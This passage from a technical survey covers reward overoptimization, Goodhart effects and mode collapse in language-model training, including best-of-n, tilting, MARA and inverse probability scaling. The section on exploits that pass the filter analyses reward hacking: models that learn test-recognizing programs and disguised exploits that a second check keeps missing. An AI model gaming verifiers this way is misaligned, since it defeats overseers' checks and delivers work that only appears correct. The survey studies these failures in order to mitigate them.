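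The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, needs no training. It draws n responses, estimates λ from them, and accepts a response with probability proportional to its multiplier. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β, whereas exact rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can need a number that grows with exp(1/β). With a suitable β, the regret matches the lower bound of √C · ε up to a constant, and the guarantee still holds when more samples are drawn. But choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

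Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-8,192 on several tasks. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy over the Phi-3-Mini model on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The method prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept n fixed at 8,192. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n would have avoided some of the loss.

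### Heavy-tailed errors

These bounds assume that rewards have a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the error in the reward can be extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One way to construct such a policy is to raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c, and leave the reference model otherwise almost unchanged. The mean reward then rises by roughly c or more, while the KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(1/tail(t)), where tail(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, this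 divergence goes to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time and is 0.15 nats from the reference model. With t = 1,000,000, it gives one once in 100,000 samples and is 0.0003 nats away. In both cases the mean proxy reward rises by more than 10, but nearly all responses are the same as before. If the extreme scores come from error, true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

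Filtering has the same weakness. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and filtering accepts only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the mean true reward of accepted responses approaches that of the reference model as the threshold rises, because responses are accepted mainly for their large positive errors. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward instead grows without limit. Best-of-n has the same weakness even though it uses only ranks, because responses with extreme errors also rank highest. The limit on how much selection can raise a response's probability still keeps expected harm down, but it doesn't make selection useful when the proxy's errors determine which responses are selected.

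Existing reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible sequences, so they may have missed some that would raise it more.

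A light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because the error and the true reward are dependent. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one unit from the mean and has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. This proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive noise, so the mean true reward of the selected responses returns to 0 as the score threshold rises.

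### Does a softer choice help?

In the running example, raising n eventually makes ordinary best-of-n return D every time, for a true reward of −1. Soft best-of-n picks a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. As n grows, it approaches the tilted distribution, which has a true reward of 0.41 at β = 1. The temperature therefore limits the damage that raising n can do.

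Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of both methods. In the limit of many samples, the bound for soft best-of-n is

√(error) · ( √C_proxy + √C_true ) + β · log C_true,

where C_proxy and C_true are one over the reference probability of the responses that are best by proxy and by true reward. The error term depends on β. It is the average squared error when β is very large, and approaches the largest squared error on any response as β shrinks to zero. Ordinary best-of-n has the largest error in its bound but lacks the last term. A softer choice thus reduces the influence of rare, severe errors, at the price of not fully exploiting the scores that are right. With a perfect proxy, only the price remains, and ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

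A smaller regret bound doesn't prove that a method is better. In the running example, the bounds are about 18 for best-of-n and 10 for soft best-of-n at its best temperature, but regret can't exceed 2.

Aminian and colleagues generated responses with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and had a language model judge their true quality. They tested two reward models for selecting responses. With the weaker one, Beaver 7B, the quality of the responses chosen by ordinary best-of-n fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. The other, ArmoRM 8B, gave scores close to the judge's.

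### Exploits that pass the filter

A model trained on filtered samples learns whatever the filter accepts, and a filter's mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model solves half of the problems, but about half are wrong if it solves only 1%. If the model solves 10% and the verifier has the error rates of the language-model verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 78% of the training data would be wrong.

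The effect of later rounds depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. If it accepts wrong answers at random, each round of filtering removes most of those that remain. If it always accepts a certain exploit, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs, the exploit's share of the accepted responses stays the same however many rounds follow.

Policy gradients can do better or worse than this. The table covers a prompt on which the model gives a correct answer and an exploit, each with small probability, and the verifier accepts both. It assumes one logit per response and exact gradients without a KL penalty.

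| Starting probabilities | Exploit after complete filtering | Exploit after small steps, once 99% of samples pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 1%, exploit 3% | 75% | 98% |
| Correct 3%, exploit 1% | 25% | 1% |

Small gradient steps favor the more common accepted response, so they nearly eliminate a rare exploit but let a common one take over. This differs from complete filtering because the steps are small, not because failed samples are used, so filtering in small steps with fresh samples would have the same effect.

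A second check can remove known exploits from the accepted data, but which ones it misses matters more than its overall detection rate. If it catches 90% of the exploits in the first row of the table, the exploit's share of the data falls from 75% to 23%. If the misses are random, another round reduces the share to 3%. But if the check always misses the same disguised version, that version stays at 23%, and the model has learned the exploit in the form that is hardest to detect. Graded rewards make this worse, because an exploit that scores higher than correct answers becomes more common relative to them every round.

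### What to monitor and what to adjust

A developer can't detect the proxy reward's errors from the proxy reward alone, so they need a second measure that training doesn't use, such as human ratings, a stronger reward model or a stricter verifier. The most informative quantity is the correlation between the two measures among the current policy's samples. Once this correlation reaches zero, further tilting stops helping, but the second measure's overall average can still look good because it is at its peak.

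For best-of-n, a single pool of samples is enough to estimate the whole curve. Draw N responses, rank them by proxy reward from lowest to highest, and obtain a true score for each. The response at rank i would win a best-of-n contest among n random members of the pool with probability

(number of ways to choose n − 1 from i − 1) / (number of ways to choose n from N).

Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected true reward for every n up to N. Both Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used an estimator of this type. Weights proportional to exp(reward/β) give the corresponding curve for tilting, so a developer can find the approximate peak before training. These estimates miss any exploit that isn't in the pool, and a one-in-a-million exploit has only a 0.8% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples. Best-of-n with moderate n will rarely find it either, but an unpenalized policy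 gradient can make it common after sampling it once.

Other warning signs are easier to check. A few scores far above the rest suggest heavy tails, or at least an effective sample size close to one. Steadily growing response length is another warning sign, since Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. With a filter, the accepted responses to the hardest prompts deserve manual review first, because they contain the highest proportion of mistakes.

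The settings that control optimization strength are n, β, the threshold and the number of rounds. When the reward is doubtful, a moderate threshold or a small n is useful because it explicitly limits how common any response can become. Clipping the reward or replacing it with ranks similarly protects methods that use exponential weights. Kwa and colleagues caution that clipping can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a stock-trading agent.

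A better reward makes stronger optimization useful, which no choice of strength setting can do. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during a run. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, their formula for PPO gives an extra gain in gold score of κ · d · log k. At the distance where a single reward model would have peaked, using four would multiply the total gain by about 2.4. This estimate assumes that α and κ stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up. They did not test either assumption.

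Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead make the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly select the response that the current reward model scores highest out of n, then train the model to score these responses lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human comparisons. A response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. On a summarization task, best-of-n with this reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with an ordinary one. PPO with this reward model and no KL penalty also performed well, although the policy moved far from the reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n. Its analysis assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the language model's final-layer features, which resembles how many reward models compute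 their scores.

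## Loss of diversity

Training on even a perfectly accurate reward can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The model may answer correctly every time but always in the same way, so a hundred samples are little more useful than one. This is a problem when a program samples many answers and keeps the best, when people want different stories or ideas, and when later training needs varied samples. Some loss of variety is desirable, though. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, users would rather read "probably" every time than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest.

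Mode collapse can come from a narrow target, a poor fit to a broad target, or the path that training takes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### When the target itself is narrow

In the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the tilted distribution, the normalizing constant cancels. This gives a formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out how diverse the target is:

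log( tilted(y₁)/tilted(y₂) ) = log( reference(y₁)/reference(y₂) ) + ( reward(y₁) − reward(y₂) )/β.

Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the higher-scoring response exp(100) times as likely as the other (more than 2.6 × 10^43). This nearly eliminates the other response, even though annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model with a noise parameter of one.

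The formula also gives the value of β at which two responses become equally likely. If C scored 1.1 instead of 1 in the running example, B would be more likely than C under the target for β above 0.1/log 2 = 0.144, and less likely for β below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a simulation with two good responses, where the formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132. In the trained policy, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

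When two responses have the same reward, the last term of the formula is zero, so the odds between them stay the same as under the reference model, however small β becomes. Ideal filtering also preserves these odds.

GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a cause of collapse, because a correct response that starts out a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. But the target only fails to add diversity here. It doesn't reduce it, since among equally rewarded responses the target is exactly as varied as the reference model. So if training with a 0/1 reward has made a model's correct answers less varied, the ideal target can't be the reason.

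Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this case in more detail. With a 0/1 reward and a reference acceptance rate a, the tilted distribution passes with probability

a · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − a + a · exp(1/β) ).

When a verifier gives a pass/fail reward, a target that passes 90% of the time needs β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. As β approaches zero, this target approaches the filtered distribution, so a tiny β does not harm its diversity. With a reward model, however, a tiny β leaves only the top-scoring response.

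### When the model can't represent the target

Many papers attribute collapse to the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains much about language models. The textbook illustration fits a single-peaked bell curve to a target with two peaks, which the curve cannot match. A model that can set every response's probability freely can match the target exactly, so minimizing forward or reverse KL leads to the same distribution. In the researchers' simulations, either penalty could produce one peak or several, depending on β.

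They add that changing the penalty to D(reference || policy) doesn't turn training into a forward-KL fit. In general, the new objective's gradient isn't the gradient of a forward KL divergence from any fixed target. Developers therefore can't assume the change will make the policy cover all the good responses.

Dymetman starts from the opposite assumption, that a language model usually can't represent the filtered distribution. Bayes' rule shows why this might be so. Let S(text) be the probability that the reference model will go on to pass the filter after writing that text. Then

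filtered(next token | text) = reference(next token | text) · S(text + next token) / S(text).

To match this distribution, the model must accurately estimate at every token how each choice changes its chance of success. On a hard mathematics problem, that could be about as difficult as solving the problem, while repeating one memorized correct response is much easier.

A small example shows what each fit does when the policy cannot represent the target distribution. Suppose a response is two words, each "yes" or "no", and a verifier accepts it if the words match. The reference model chooses both words at random, and the policy must choose them independently. The filtered distribution gives "yes yes" and "no no" probability 1/2 each. The best forward-KL fit still chooses each word at random, so it fails half the time. For any β below 0.5, the KL-regularized optimum favors one word, and at β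 = 0.1 it gives a single answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Dymetman's example uses responses of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with a verifier that checks whether the first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token from the previous one alone, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The best fit in the other direction, using forward KL, covers more of the passing sequences and stays much closer to the filtered distribution, but it passes only 39% of the time.

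The two analyses are compatible because they make different assumptions about how flexible the model is. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so Dymetman's example shows that this kind of collapse is possible, but not that it is common. Dymetman also tried a policy that sees both previous tokens and can therefore match the filtered distribution exactly. Gradient ascent still collapsed at small β when it started from the base model, but collapsed much less when it started from the solution for a moderate β. Since the target was broad and the policy could represent it, the path of training must have caused the collapse.

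### How gradient steps favor the likelier answer

The effect of the path is easy to derive for a policy with one logit per response. Let p be the probability of a correct response. Raising the logit of response y changes p at the rate

policy(y) · ( accepted(y) − p ),

where accepted(y) is 1 or 0. For a correct response, this is policy(y) · (1 − p). If B and C are both correct, one small policy-gradient step of size η changes the log-odds of B against C by

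η · (1 − p) · ( policy(B) − policy(C) ).

This is positive whenever B is already more likely than C, so the step widens the gap between two equally good responses. Filtering with fresh samples climbs log p, whose gradient is the same vector divided by p. The change in the log-odds is then

η · ((1 − p)/p) · ( policy(B) − policy(C) ).

On a single prompt, exact small gradient steps on p and on log p follow the same path at different speeds, so dropping the failed samples does not protect against loss of diversity.

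Fine-tuning on a frozen filtered set behaves differently. The gradient of its objective with respect to a response's logit is

filtered(y) − policy(y).

The first step is the same as with fresh filtered samples. But if B later exceeds its share of the frozen data, this gradient becomes negative and moves B back toward that share. Fresh samples don't correct B in this way, because the proportions of B and C among them come from the current policy. Training to convergence on the frozen set therefore restores the original odds.

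The table shows the difference when a verifier accepts only B and C, which start at two to one.

| Training | Acceptance rate | Odds of B to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2 to 1 |
| Exact small steps on p or log p | 90% | 4.7 to 1 |
| Exact small steps on p or log p | 99% | 19 to 1 |
| Exact small steps on p or log p | 99.9% | 83 to 1 |
| Frozen filtered set, to convergence | 100% | 2 to 1 |

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for pure expected reward, in which each response's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. They conclude that collapse is inevitable. In the example above, the odds grow without limit, but more and more slowly, because the factor 1 − p shrinks toward zero. Sinha et al. also state that their equation holds whatever the KL regularization,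 but this is true only of the reward's contribution to the update. A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back toward those of the reference model.

Their grid experiment shows how an answer can have an early advantage without being better. Two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but ended up reaching the outcome with 35 paths almost every time. A language model might similarly favor an answer that it can express in more ways.

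A policy trained only on successes also drifts at random after its accuracy reaches 100%. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that, for a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no baseline or KL penalty, this drift never increases diversity on average. The divergence D(uniform || policy), taken over the correct options, is a convex function of the logits. By Jensen's inequality, random logit shifts with zero mean can't lower its expected value, so on average the policy moves away from an even spread over those options.

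Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer that learned to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached perfect training accuracy, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair of endpoints. Further training lowered accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy. GRPO avoids this drift, but it still favors the more likely answer while some samples fail.

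### Answers missing from small samples

A frozen filtered set preserves the relative odds of correct responses only on average. A response that makes up 10% of the correct responses has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being missing from 20 kept samples, and a 66% chance of being missing from four. Responses are most likely to go missing on hard prompts, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time gives only about two correct responses in 192 attempts.

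Repeated rounds make the loss worse. If the model exactly reproduces the mix in its N kept samples, the probability that two new samples differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, on average. With 20 samples kept per round, about 60% of the original probability remains after ten rounds. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. A response that disappears from the data in one round can return in the next only if the model still assigns it some probability.

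Real models don't memorize each prompt's samples so exactly. A model trained on one kept response per prompt can still learn to vary its responses if similar prompts have different responses and it generalizes across them. Training for many epochs weakens this effect, because the model can memorize which response belongs to which prompt. Removing duplicates also helps preserve diversity by giving rare responses more weight, although it can't recover a response that was never sampled.

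### The dispute over conditioning and RLHF

People on the forum LessWrong have debated whether conditioning preserves variety better than RLHF. One argument for conditioning is that a model conditioned on a high rating is still trained to match a distribution of text, while RLHF with a weak KL penalty removes any variation that affects the reward. By this argument, fine-tuning on highly rated samples should also preserve more variety than RLHF.

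The main objection concerned text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, and a widely read post attributed such behavior to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this. The model had lost diversity without RLHF, after OpenAI fine-tuned it on highly rated samples.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post based on work at the company Conjecture, compared this model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token distribution wasn't consistently more spread out than those of the two trained models. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty may help preserve diversity, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has none.

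A commenter replied that next-token entropy is the wrong measure, because a model can have many choices at each word and still end every story the same way. The commenter found the RLHF model's poems much more uniform than those of text-davinci-002, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed worse calibration after RLHF.

text-davinci-002 shows that imitating highly rated samples doesn't always preserve variety. This is consistent with the claim about ideal conditioning, because fine-tuning trains a model to match whatever distribution the samples came from. The post mentions speculation that RLHF models wrote some of text-davinci-002's training samples. If so, that distribution may already have been narrow. OpenAI also published too little about the training to rule out overfitting.

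### Measured diversity by method

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced diversity both among responses to the same prompt and across prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think models reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

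| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both families, but it did not train on filtered samples from the model itself. The Think data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from several sources. Instruct training started from the fine-tuned Think model, whose distribution was already narrow, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so fine-tuning on broad data can widen a distribution again.

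RL applied directly to the base model kept 93% of its diversity, but this is limited evidence in favor of policy gradients because these models also improved much less. On GSM8K, their accuracy was 49% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. In the Instruct family, the RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. RL can therefore narrow a model sharply on a task with one dominant solution, even though its average effect over the 15 tasks was small.

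Some of the measured loss comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring diversity among correct responses alone. The share of the drop that remained was 38% on the coding benchmark MBPP and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. A lower diversity score can therefore mean fewer mistakes or fewer good alternatives, depending on the task.

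Their results also support the commenter's objection to next-token entropy. On a story-writing task, the Think model's wording became more varied (its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but the content of its stories became more similar (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). A language model judge still preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

More direct comparisons with policy gradients don't favor filtering fresh samples. When Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained only on successes, their model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it did after GRPO. Chaudhry's GRPO models solved about as many problems in 64 attempts as the base model did. MaxRL, which is closely related to filtering, did better than GRPO when given many attempts. So the details of the update affect diversity at least as much as whether the method counts as filtering.

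### Changing the reward to spread probability

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, changes the target. It leaves the reward of any response below a chosen threshold unchanged. Above the threshold, it picks as an anchor, z, the good response that the reference model gives most often, and sets

new reward(y) = reward(z) + β · log( reference(z)/reference(y) ).

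The new reward gives a rare good response a bonus that exactly offsets its low reference probability. Substituting this reward into the tilted distribution gives every response above the threshold the same weight, reference(z) · exp(reward(z)/β).

They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. The target is hard to use as an explanation for the runs that collapsed to 2, since the ideal policy would have kept the base model's preference for 1. A more likely explanation is noise, together with the tendency of gradient steps to reinforce whichever answer is already more probable.

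A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts using one reward model and scored responses to the test prompts using another. "Distinct responses" counts the meaningfully different responses Qwen3-1.7B gave.

| Method | Test reward | Varied wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
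| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, D(policy to reference) penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, D(reference to policy) penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved test reward and the variety of wording, but not semantic diversity. The standard errors for distinct responses are about 0.25, so only the last row shows a noticeable gain on that measure. In drug discovery, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another, but broader structural diversity changed little.

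### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues change the gradient instead, by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from appearing more often. The average update then follows the gradient of

Σ reward(o) · log policy(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o. This is a forward-KL fit to a distribution proportional to reward. With B and C as the only correct responses, filtering on fresh samples climbs log( policy(B) + policy(C) ), which any mixture of the two maximizes. Inverse probability scaling climbs log policy(B) + log policy(C), which has its maximum at an even split.

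They added this scaling to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid hypotheses. The table shows the share of those hypotheses that each model's samples recovered. FlowRL is another method that trains a model toward a reward-based distribution.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
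| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% on causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and probability clipping. With groups of four responses, the method recovered only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO, because four samples give a poor estimate of an outcome's probability. With larger groups, recovery ranged from 25.6% to 43.9%.

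The method also generated molecules much better than the standard algorithm, REINVENT, but one of the REINVENT results looks unusually weak. On the second drug-discovery task, Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT found an average of one high-scoring molecule, compared with 1,478 for their method. GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and score threshold. The two setups differ, since Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 reward evaluations, too few to find that many molecules.

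Inverse scaling also requires defining when two responses count as the same outcome. On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, grouping by final answer puts every correct solution in one outcome. The scaled reward then gives the gradient of log p and does nothing to preserve different methods of reaching the answer.

Spreading probability evenly is risky when the reward is wrong. The table shows the results of applying both remedies to the running example's proxy reward, with a MARA threshold of 1.

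| Target | A | B | C | D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| MARA, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both targets make the exploit more likely because its rarity no longer protects against it. MARA would make even a one-in-a-million exploit as likely as the most common good response, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any response can become. A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts many incoherent texts that happen to end with the correct answer, and MARA's ideal target gives each of them the same weight as a clear solution. In practice, the model would have to sample such texts before training could reinforce them.

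### Matching a broader distribution

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to reverse KL and add a distribution-matching term to GRPO. For each group of responses, they compute target shares proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. They compute the policy's shares from each response's average log-probability per token, and penalize the squared difference between the two sets of shares. Two sampled responses with the same reward have the same target share, so the term pushes their average log-probabilities together.

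They tested the method on optimization problems such as finding short routes. Their score measures a solution's quality relative to one from a conventional solver, and invalid solutions score zero. The method scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

Better solutions are consistent with broader exploration, but these scores don't measure diversity. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the visual problems, almost the same as GRPO. Li and colleagues report that their method had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which they interpret as structured diversity. Their results support combining the two losses more strongly than they support the reverse KL explanation.

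A more direct approach is to aim at the filtered distribution itself while still drawing fresh samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that samples from the current policy can give the same gradient as a frozen filtered set if each one has the weight

filtered(y) / policy(y).

Suppose gradient steps have moved the running example to 94% B and 5% C, although the filtered shares are two thirds and one third. A sample of B then has a weight of 0.71 and a sample of C a weight of 6.6, so training moves the odds of B to C back toward two to one. As the policy improves, it wastes fewer samples on responses that fail. Rare correct responses still have large weights, which makes the gradient noisy. Training also does not correct the share of a response that the policy no longer produces.

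Dymetman, a co-author of that work, reports that it also tested a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Those closer to forward KL gave more diversity and those closer to reverse KL gave more precision, the same trade-off as in Dymetman's three-token example. Developers who need one reliable answer may therefore want a different divergence from those who plan to sample hundreds, even with the same verifier and filtered target.
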